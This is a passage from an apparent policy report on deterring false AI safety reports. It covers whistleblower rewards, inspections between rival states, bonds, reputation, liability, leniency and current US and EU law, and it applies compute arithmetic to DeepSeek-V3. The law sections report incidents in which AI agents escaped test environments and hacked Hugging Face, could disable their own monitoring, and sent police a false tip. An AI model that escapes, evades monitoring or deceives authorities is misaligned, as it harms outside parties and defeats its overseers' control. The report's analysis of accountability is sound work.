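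Kean's text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for breaches of American export controls, if the fine exceeded $1 million. It also responds to the usual objections to rewards:

| Problem | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| False tips | Officials could bar people who repeatedly send tips that are not credible, and anyone who knowingly lied would lose protection from retaliation |
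| Delay | Officials would consider how promptly the person reported when setting the award |
| Retaliation | A dismissed whistleblower could sue to get the job back, with double the lost pay and legal costs |
| Slow officials | They would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and, if so, open an investigation |

People who are not American citizens could also receive awards. A technician at a Malaysian data centre could report smuggled chips anonymously through a lawyer, and would have to reveal their identity only if officials required it before paying the award. The United States could therefore reward foreign insiders without their governments' consent. But the award depends on the money American officials collect, and a smuggler with no assets within their reach may never pay. An American court also could not protect the technician from retaliation abroad.

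### A whistleblower programme between rival states

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, one of which is an insider-reporting programme that both sides would accept in advance. The reports are meant to catch false declarations, secret data centres and attempts to fool the other checks. Scher and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers and interviews to enforce their proposed ban on certain AI research, which can advance without the large chip clusters that other checks look for.

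A state under suspicion could watch its engineers' offices and tamper with their phones and computers, so encrypted messages would not be enough to protect insiders who report a lie. It would instead have to send relevant employees at regular intervals to a nearby building secured by the inspecting state. They would all go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not reveal who had talked.

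An employee may also know something that contradicts a declaration without realising it. During the visit, each employee would read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether they were accurate. They would read the text on a computer in a room with one representative from each state, neither of whom could see the screen. This would prevent the inspecting state from learning trade secrets from the text and the employee's own government from watching what they read. Both sides would agree in advance which questions inspectors could ask, and employees could tell their government if inspectors pressed them for anything else.

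The inspecting state could encourage people to speak by offering money or asylum. It would pay only for allegations it could confirm independently, which would reduce the incentive to invent them. Asylum may matter more than money, because a reward is of little use to someone who cannot leave. Even then, the inspected state could punish relatives who stayed behind, and the proposal includes no clear way to prevent that.

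The number of people who know a secret depends on what the state is hiding. A secret data centre needs builders, chip suppliers, electricians and accountants, any of whom could report it, but a false evaluation result might involve only the testers and a few managers. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors, 85 of them in core roles, while Google's first Gemini paper names 1,254. If all of GPT-4's contributors knew of a lie and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there would be a 94% chance that someone reported it in that time. If only the core contributors knew, the chance would be 57%.

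A government that expected these interviews would tell as few people as possible about the lie and choose them for their loyalty. It could also leave important employees off the list it gave inspectors, or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and check whether each interviewee knew what someone in that job should know. They could not interview everyone at the largest suppliers, since the chip maker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is unclear whether rewards and protection would get insiders to report if a government made a determined effort to divide up the work and select loyal staff.

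Automation would make such secrets easier to keep, because a project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few. The paper suggests requiring developers to train AI systems used for engineering to report violations and refuse to help with them. A government could have engineers remove that training, but those engineers would then know about the violation and could report it.

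## Can money or reputation staked in advance keep a report honest?

After an insider or an auditor exposes a lie, the company may be bankrupt or several years into an appeal before anyone can collect the penalty. A *bond* is meant to avoid this by having the company put up money or another asset in advance, which it loses if its report proves false.

### How a bond works

American coal companies have posted bonds for almost 50 years, although these bonds guarantee work rather than the truth of a report. A 1977 federal law requires the companies to restore the land they mine. Before a mine opens, the regulator, usually a state agency, estimates the cost of restoration and demands a bond for that amount. If the company doesn't finish the job, the regulator uses the bond to pay for the rest.

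The company can hand over cash or other assets, or pay a type of insurer called a surety to guarantee the amount. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on coal mining, and the section after it, set out how the company gets its bond back. The company applies to the regulator, which must inspect the site within 30 days. The regulator may return 60% of the bond once the company has refilled and regraded the land and fixed the drainage. It returns the last part only after new plants have grown successfully for five years, or 10 in dry areas.

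The same law prevents companies from gaining by delay. A company that wants to contest a fine must first pay it into a holding account within 30 days or lose the right to contest it. If the company wins, it gets the money back with at least 6% interest.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which gained $1 billion from a lie, delays its $1.8 billion fine for five years by appealing. If its money earns 8% a year, the fine costs it only about $1.2 billion at today's value. The chance of detection needed to deter the lie then rises from 36% to 45%. If the regulator already holds the $1.8 billion, the developer can't use that money while the dispute continues.

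A surety pays even if the company is bankrupt, which a fine cannot ensure. But a company that expects to go bankrupt may not care about the surety's loss, so staking its own cash deters it better. The surety, though, has its own reason to investigate customers and charge more to those it distrusts.

### Mine bonds that were too small

Regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal mine bonds in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of restoring the land in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the other 26%.

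Some bonds fell short because regulators miscalculated. Kentucky, for example, left out costs such as moving equipment to the site. Others fell short because the law bars regulators from approving a mine that they expect to pollute water for a long time, so the original bond never includes the cost of treating such pollution. If the pollution happens anyway, the company may no longer be able to pay more. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by sizing a bond on the assumption that the developer's safety report is roughly right.

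Some states also accept smaller bonds from companies that pay into a shared fund. The Virginia Conservation Network (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules, says Virginia's fund is chronically short of money because the fees don't reflect real costs. Another campaign group, Appalachian Voices, estimated that restoring mines closed or idled since 1977 in seven states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, while those states had $3.8 billion in bonds (The Rural Blog, 2021).

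The weakest arrangement is the self-bond, in which a financially strong company only promises to pay. "There is no money behind that promise," the head of the federal mining regulator said in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016). Three of the four largest American coal companies, with more than $2 billion in self-bonds among them, had just filed for bankruptcy.

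In 2015 Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt before doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond, because closing the mine would have made restoration less likely. In return, Wyoming got a priority claim to only $61 million if the company was liquidated. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

For months, Wyoming had no security from a company that was already bankrupt, which is when a state needs it. A mining industry spokesman fairly told Courthouse News that GAO had not named one self-bonded company that failed to restore its land, and by October 2017 the three bankrupt companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. GAO recommended that Congress end self-bonding, and as of February 2026 it recorded that Congress had not done so.

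Regulators may also hesitate to seize a bond that is too small to cover the cleanup. If they push a coal company into bankruptcy, they become responsible for restoring its land without enough money to do so, as an expert explained in Canary Media's *Will the dying coal industry leave its mess for others to clean up?*

### When a good name is worth more than a lie

A company with a good reputation already has something to lose. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out when this is enough to keep the company honest. In its model, no court enforces promises and customers cannot judge a product's quality before buying. But if a company cheats one customer, all the others find out and never buy its better products again.

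Even then, a company in a fully competitive market will cheat, because it has no extra profit to lose. It stays honest only if it can charge enough above its costs that its future profits from being trusted are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler credit an early version of this idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

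Suppose being trusted brings a developer extra profit every year, and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year. To outweigh a lie worth $1 billion, the extra profit must be at least $100 million a year if discovery is certain, or about $278 million if the chance of discovery is 36%. Those figures assume the profit would continue forever. If the developer expects it to last only three years, the profit must be about $400 million a year even if discovery is certain. A developer that believes one company will soon win the whole market therefore has little reason to protect its reputation.

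There is good evidence that markets punish some lies heavily. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was investors correcting the inflated value, and 9% was expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would deal with the company on worse terms.

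When a company was caught inflating its value, it lost each inflated dollar plus another $3.08. If the inflated dollar is the whole gain, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery reaches about 25%. Dyck and his co-authors estimated that about one corporate fraud in three is discovered, so on average these lies should have lost money. Companies probably lied anyway partly because managers can collect bonuses or sell shares before discovery, while shareholders bear most of the loss.

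The study has two weaknesses. It covers only companies that were caught, and it attributes to reputation any loss that the other causes don't explain, so any error in estimating the other losses changes the estimate for reputation.

Reputation also protects only the people a company does business with. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* summarises a study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly of 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation, but expected fines and clean-up costs explained most of the fall. The part due to reputation was statistically indistinguishable from zero, because most of the victims were not customers or suppliers.

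This difference matters a great deal for AI. If a developer cheats its customers by exaggerating how well its model writes software, they can leave. But they may be happy with the product even if the developer endangers the public by hiding the model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

### The credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, and their business appears to depend entirely on being trusted. Yet before the 2008 financial crisis, the largest agencies gave their top rating to tens of thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave that rating in 2006.

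The banks that created the securities chose and paid the rating agencies, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. Not every bad rating was a lie, because some analysts sincerely believed that house prices would not fall nationwide, but others had doubts. In December 2006 a manager at Standard & Poor's wrote in an email that he hoped he and his colleagues would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell.

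Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle American lawsuits over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Investors kept using both agencies, partly because financial rules required many funds and banks to use ratings from approved agencies. By 2024 Moody's annual revenue was about three times what it had been in 2007. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works only if customers can leave. If governments required AI developers to use one of two or three approved testing companies, those companies could survive a scandal in the same way.

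### What Argentina and Senegal lost

Governments also have reputations, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to use them to enforce its rule that members supply accurate economic data. From 2007 Argentina's government reported inflation of around 10% a year, while private economists estimated about 25%. The lower figure hid a political failure and reduced what the government owed on debt linked to inflation.

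The IMF found Argentina in breach in July 2011. On 1 February 2013 it censured the country and gave it until 29 September to correct its data (IMF, 2013). The IMF had never censured a member before, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*. The IMF could next have barred Argentina from borrowing, then suspended its voting rights (Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures*, 2013).

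In December 2013 the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had not adopted the measures the fund had demanded. Its board set new deadlines, running until February 2015, because Argentina was working on a new price index, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. A new president took office in December 2015 and rebuilt the statistics agency. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure in November 2016, more than five years after finding the breach.

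The threat to cut off loans meant little to Argentina in 2013, because it had repaid the IMF in 2006 and wasn't asking for more. Voters probably did more than the IMF's censure to make Argentina report its data honestly. In 2018, when it was reporting honestly and facing a currency crisis, Argentina obtained the largest loan in the IMF's history.

Senegal had more at stake because it was already borrowing. After a change of government in 2024, officials discovered that the previous administration had misreported the country's debt. The IMF put the hidden amount at more than $11 billion and froze a $1.8 billion loan programme, according to Reuters (*IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement*, 2026). When a country has received money based on false data, the IMF can ask for early repayment or grant a waiver. In September 2026 its staff agreed on a new $2.2 billion programme, for which Senegal needs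 such a waiver. *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (Ncube, 2026) reported in mid-November that the IMF still had not approved it.

This penalty was much larger than Argentina's, but it fell on the government that revealed the lie rather than the one that told it. A leader who expects to leave office before anyone checks has little reason to fear such a penalty, and a successor has a reason to keep quiet about the lie. An AI agreement could reduce both problems by treating a new government's voluntary correction much more leniently than a lie that inspectors expose.

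### What could a state stake on an AI agreement?

States have occasionally deposited money with a neutral party. In 1981, after the American hostage crisis in Tehran, Iran agreed to place $1 billion of its frozen assets in an account in the Netherlands. An international tribunal in The Hague decided American companies' claims against Iran, and successful claims were paid from the account. Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. American claimants received about $2.5 billion, but Iran stopped topping up the account in the 1990s. The tribunal could not force it to resume, so a deposit like this is reliable only for the money already in it.

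The United States and China could each make a similar deposit, but it would have to be enormous for either to notice losing it. Each would also need to trust the country that held the money. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China is unlikely to accept the same risk.

Trade is a larger stake, and it already exists. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten sharp trade restrictions to get China to agree to limits on both countries. Once an agreement existed, the two countries could stake the same trade on honest declarations, and each would restrict specified goods if the other made a false one.

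By mid-April 2025 the United States had raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China had raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%. About a month later they agreed to cut them to 30% and 10%. Both had found a near-total halt to trade too expensive, so a threat to stop all trade over a disputed FLOP count would be hard to believe. Smaller steps would be more credible, such as the United States suspending shipments of advanced chips and China suspending shipments of rare earth metals.

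A stake also deters lying only if a country that reports honestly gets to keep it. If Washington would restrict chip sales to China anyway, for military or commercial reasons, China loses nothing more by misreporting. Both governments would have to promise not to restrict the staked trade over other disputes, and that promise would be hard to keep through a change of president.

### An example bond for a safety report

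A bond is easier to arrange for a company than for a state, because a court can enforce it. Suppose a developer must publish a safety report with a new model, and an honest report would delay the release for three months while engineers add safeguards. If the model earns $100 million a month, the developer gains $300 million by lying and keeps it even if someone later exposes the lie.

Suppose also that there is a 40% chance of someone exposing and proving the lie while the bond is in force. The deterrence formula then requires a bond of at least $300 million divided by 0.4, or $750 million. If a surety charged 2% of the bond annually, an honest developer would pay $15 million a year.

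The developer would forfeit the bond if it knew, or should have known, that one of a fixed set of statements was false. The statements would cover the FLOP used in training, which dangerous-capability tests the developer ran, how much elicitation it used, what the results were, and whether the tested model is the one it released. The developer would not have to guarantee that the model is safe. If it found and corrected an honest mistake within 30 days, it would lose nothing.

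The regulator would bring the case, but three independent experts would decide it within 90 days. The developer and the regulator would each choose one, and those two would choose the third. The money would not move during any appeal. The regulator could promise a whistleblower 10% of a forfeited bond, or $75 million.

The bond would last two years. Coal regulators return most of a bond early because they can see that much of the work is done, but a false report remains false. It therefore makes more sense to hold the full amount for the whole period.

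The experts would sometimes make mistakes. If they wrongly took the bond from 5% of honest developers, the bond would have to rise to about $857 million to deter lying, and honest developers would lose an average of $43 million. The statements must therefore be about what the developer did. Whether a model "could" help someone build a weapon is open to argument, but test records can show whether the developer made 500 attempts or five. A developer could still run weak tests and describe them truthfully, so the regulator would have to set a minimum standard of testing.

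Few start-ups could post a $750 million bond, but the size of the bond depends on the gain from lying. A company that would gain only $3 million needs a bond of $7.5 million. Sureties would still charge a new company more because it has no track record. The coal industry dealt with this problem through shared funds and self-bonds, which moved the risk to the public, so helping new companies directly with their premiums would be safer.

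A bond doesn't work when the developer's potential gain is very large. If a developer believes that releasing first is worth $100 billion, the bond would have to be $250 billion, about 25 times the combined value of all American coal mine bonds in 2017. A regulator dealing with such a developer needs the power to stop the release until someone else has checked the report.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

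Strict liability would make developers pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful, which would avoid arguments about which statements were false. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, Kahn (2026) compares this to the rule many places have for people who keep tigers. The idea gained support in October 2026 after several incidents involving AI agents. In one, an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company did not tell the authorities until months later.

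Strict liability would reduce what a developer gains by hiding a danger, since the developer would have to pay for the harm either way. It would also remove one reason to avoid looking for dangers. Under ordinary negligence law, a test that finds a risk can become evidence against the company that ran it, but under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the risk.

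However, nobody pays until harm occurs, so a lie that causes none costs nothing. Victims may also struggle to prove which model was involved, and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Kahn adds that strict liability could discourage open-source models and push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of unpaid damages. American nuclear operators must each buy $500 million of cover and contribute to a joint fund after a large accident, and the two together provide about $16 billion. Insurers would also question developers before covering them, and could refuse to renew a policy after a false answer. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and none exist for AI catastrophes. In January 2026 American insurers began using standard clauses that exclude generative AI harms from ordinary business policies.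 A government that made cover compulsory might therefore have to provide much of it itself, which would again leave the public guaranteeing the developer's report.

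## What does a false report cost an AI developer under current law?

No law yet requires AI developers to stake money on their reports. A developer that misreports risks only what a court or regulator can impose afterwards, which depends heavily on whom it misled. Six laws cover most cases:

| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
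| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | False statements and missing reports | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, among other breaches | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Misleading investors | The SEC, prosecutors and investors | Loss of the gain, a penalty as large again, and prison for individuals |
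| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceiving consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Often only an order, then about $53,000 for each breach of it |
| California's unfair competition law | Statements likely to deceive the public | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment |

### The laws written for AI

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A false statement is a violation only if it is material, meaning important enough to affect a reader's judgment. It is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

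Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow the safety framework they publish, and they must not mislead anyone about whether they do. Only these developers face fines under SB 53, so a smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and lies about the model's dangers breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set maximums ten times as high, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that lowered them and brought the act closer to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

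The EU's rules are much tougher. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model for supplying false information on purpose or through negligence, so a developer can't escape a fine by deliberately not finding out the truth. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer the Commission is an offence in itself. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, which could cost its developer more than the fine.

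### Lies to investors and customers

American authorities have used older laws to punish false claims about AI for several years. Most cases concern *AI-washing*, which means exaggerating how much AI a product uses or how well it works. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that its algorithms learned from their spending and social media data, but it had never used the data that way.

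In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its system removed the need for human order-takers, although people were helping with the great majority of orders. The SEC did not fine it. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, faces a more serious threat, because he is charged with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry up to 20 years in prison.

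One FTC case involved a claim much like a false evaluation result. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said in April 2025 that independent testing had put the figure at 53%. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support, but it paid no fine. The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first offence, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money.

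Securities law can deter more strongly because its penalties grow with the gain. If a company has to give up what it gained from a lie and pay the same amount again, lying stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 50%, however large the gain. But investigators must usually prove that the company meant to deceive investors or was reckless.

All of these companies overstated what their AI could do. A regulator worried about biological weapons needs to catch developers that deliberately understate their AI's abilities. The older laws are less suited to that, because a hidden danger usually costs customers nothing. Investors could lose money if exposure of the danger lowered the company's value, so a developer that sells shares to the public takes some additional risk by hiding it.

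### Fines beside revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and would take in $3 million, New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation, in about 23 minutes.

The EU's 3% limit on fines equals about 11 days of a year's turnover. The limit is based on the previous financial year, so it can be far below 3% of current turnover for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would allow a fine of about $170 million, compared with about $2 billion for a full year at its 2026 rate.

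A $170 million fine deters a lie worth $1 billion only if the chance of detection is at least 85%, even if the developer loses the gain when caught. If the developer keeps the gain, the fine cannot deter the lie. Legislators could fix this by basing the maximum fine on turnover in the 12 months before the decision.

### The first investigations

The Commission began using its powers in late summer 2026 by sending requests for information. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape while their developer is testing them. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but it also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks that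 arise during development. That requirement would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

Whatever the answer, both companies already sell models in the EU, so they would probably risk a fine by answering the Commission's questions falsely.

The FTC also subpoenaed both companies, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October. It sought internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). A subpoena does not mean the FTC has found a violation, but internal records are the evidence most likely to show whether a company knew its public statements were false.

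Even voluntary promises can matter to the FTC. OpenAI and other developers recently accepted a nonbinding White House framework that includes more internal oversight and independent audits (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). They are free to abandon these commitments, but a company that falsely claims to be keeping them may be deceiving its customers.

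### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has several times in 2026 accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

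The September accusation is simpler to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, as SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers for them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

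OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". According to the Midas Project, however, that framework does not cover loss of control, so it can't fully replace the missing tiers.

If the group is right, OpenAI broke a promise but did not necessarily make a false statement, because readers could see that the tiers were missing. OpenAI would have misreported if it had done no such assessment and implied that it had. SB 53 covers both failures, and three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

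### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The case arose from an attack that July, in which hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. Attorney General Bonta calls these statements misleading. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI later admitted to his office that it had lost control of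 agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

The complaint's caption cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, and to make two OpenAI entities each pay $2,500 per violation. He may have chosen the older unfair competition law because it is easier to use than SB 53. Under it, he has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that they concerned a catastrophic risk, and good faith is no defence. The law also lets courts penalise breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case.

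How much OpenAI might pay depends mainly on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000 for the two entities together. If it counted a million Californians who received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a high count in 2022, when it upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

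*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His reply answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of deception, because similar incidents at other labs do not show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

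Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If OpenAI gave the European Commission an incomplete answer, it could face a fine of up to 3% of turnover. In California, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, which gives a company more reason to delay.

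Other states have sued OpenAI mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's case also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses him and the company of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI. The state's deceptive practices law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Suing an executive may deter lying more than suing the company, because shareholders bear most of a corporate fine. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

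### Will developers promise less and test less?

Penalties for broken promises could lead developers to make fewer promises. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If OpenAI had never promised to publish risk tiers, nobody could accuse it of leaving them out. Vague wording also protects developers, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

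Developers may also decide it is safer not to look for problems or talk about them. Bonta's evidence includes the incident count OpenAI gave his office, its disclosure in early October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a paper in which it reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers could reasonably advise against doing such research, or at least against publishing it.

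There is little evidence so far that developers have reacted this way. OpenAI published its more detailed framework after SB 53 took effect. But these laws are new and nobody appears to have paid a fine under them, so developers have had little reason to become cautious.

Lawmakers can limit the problem by making testing compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work. A developer that skips those tests breaks the law even if it publishes nothing false. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and to publish a summary of the results, but it leaves the choice of tests to the developer. A stronger law would list the dangers every developer must test for and set a minimum amount of elicitation.

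Compulsory testing doesn't give developers a reason to reveal mistakes, though. If a developer discovers six months after a release that it tested the wrong version of its model, correcting the report may mean admitting a violation.

### Leniency for those who report themselves

American aviation has spent 50 years trying to get pilots to report errors they could be punished for. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood a landing clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and reported it to their company, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began collecting reports of such errors. In 1976 it handed this work to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

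NASA removes names and identifying details from reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System before it shares what it learns. Pilots who report an accidental violation within 10 days generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA later learns of the violation from another source. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA has received around two million reports through the system. Nobody knows how many it would have received without the promise of leniency, or how much that promise contributed to the later fall in crashes.

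The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which dates from 1995, offers companies a similar deal. A company that finds a violation through its own regular audits must report it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. In return, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine, though it can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. In the deterrence formula, the company escapes the penalty, F, but may lose the gain, G, so it can't count on profiting by breaking the rules first and confessing later.

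Leniency works only if keeping quiet is risky. Suppose a developer finds an honest error in a safety report, and correcting it would cost $20 million in delays. If the developer keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover the error, and the developer will then have to pay for both the correction and a fine.

| | Maximum fine of $1.8 billion | Maximum fine of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
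| Average cost of staying silent | $182 million | $2.1 million |
| Cost of reporting without leniency | $1,820 million | $21 million |
| Cost of reporting with leniency | $20 million | $20 million |

Leniency changes the developer's best choice from silence to reporting under the larger fine, but under SB 53's fine the developer does better by staying silent, with or without leniency. Evidence on the environmental policy fits this reasoning. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

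Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that companies typically used the policy to disclose minor violations, such as mistakes in record-keeping. AI developers might likewise disclose clerical errors in a FLOP count but not a dangerous capability, since disclosing the capability would cost them far more.

An AI regulator would have to adapt the environmental rules, which exclude violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. Under those rules, a developer would get no protection for anything it discovered in a compulsory test, so the duty to test would undermine the promise of leniency. An AI version would have to cover those discoveries, but it should still exclude developers that knew their report was false when they made it and those that confess only after a victim or investigator has discovered the problem. Such a rule would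 not have protected OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, but it might have given the company some protection for other incidents that it found and reported before the subpoena.

California partly separates incident reporting from enforcement, because developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services rather than to the attorney general, who can sue them. But that office can share the reports with other state agencies, and SB 53 offers no leniency to a developer that reports its own violation.

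## Can a declared training run be checked?

A large training run occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks, so it leaves more evidence than most things an AI developer reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, divides the checking of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks. One is to test whether the declared models, data and code meet the rules. The other three are to make sure that the declarations are accurate and complete, and for a training run they come down to these questions:

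- Does the developer describe the declared run truthfully?
- Did the declared chips do any other large-scale work?
- Does anyone have undeclared chips or sites?

A developer could spread a violation across these categories, for example by doing half of a banned run on declared chips and the other half at a secret site. The RAND paper therefore suggests setting the threshold for investigation below the banned amount. If an agreement banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would investigate any unexplained 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at either place.

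### Do DeepSeek-V3's figures fit together?

The cheapest check on a declared run is arithmetic. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually full figures for one of its models in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual rule of thumb applies to the smaller number. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

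6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

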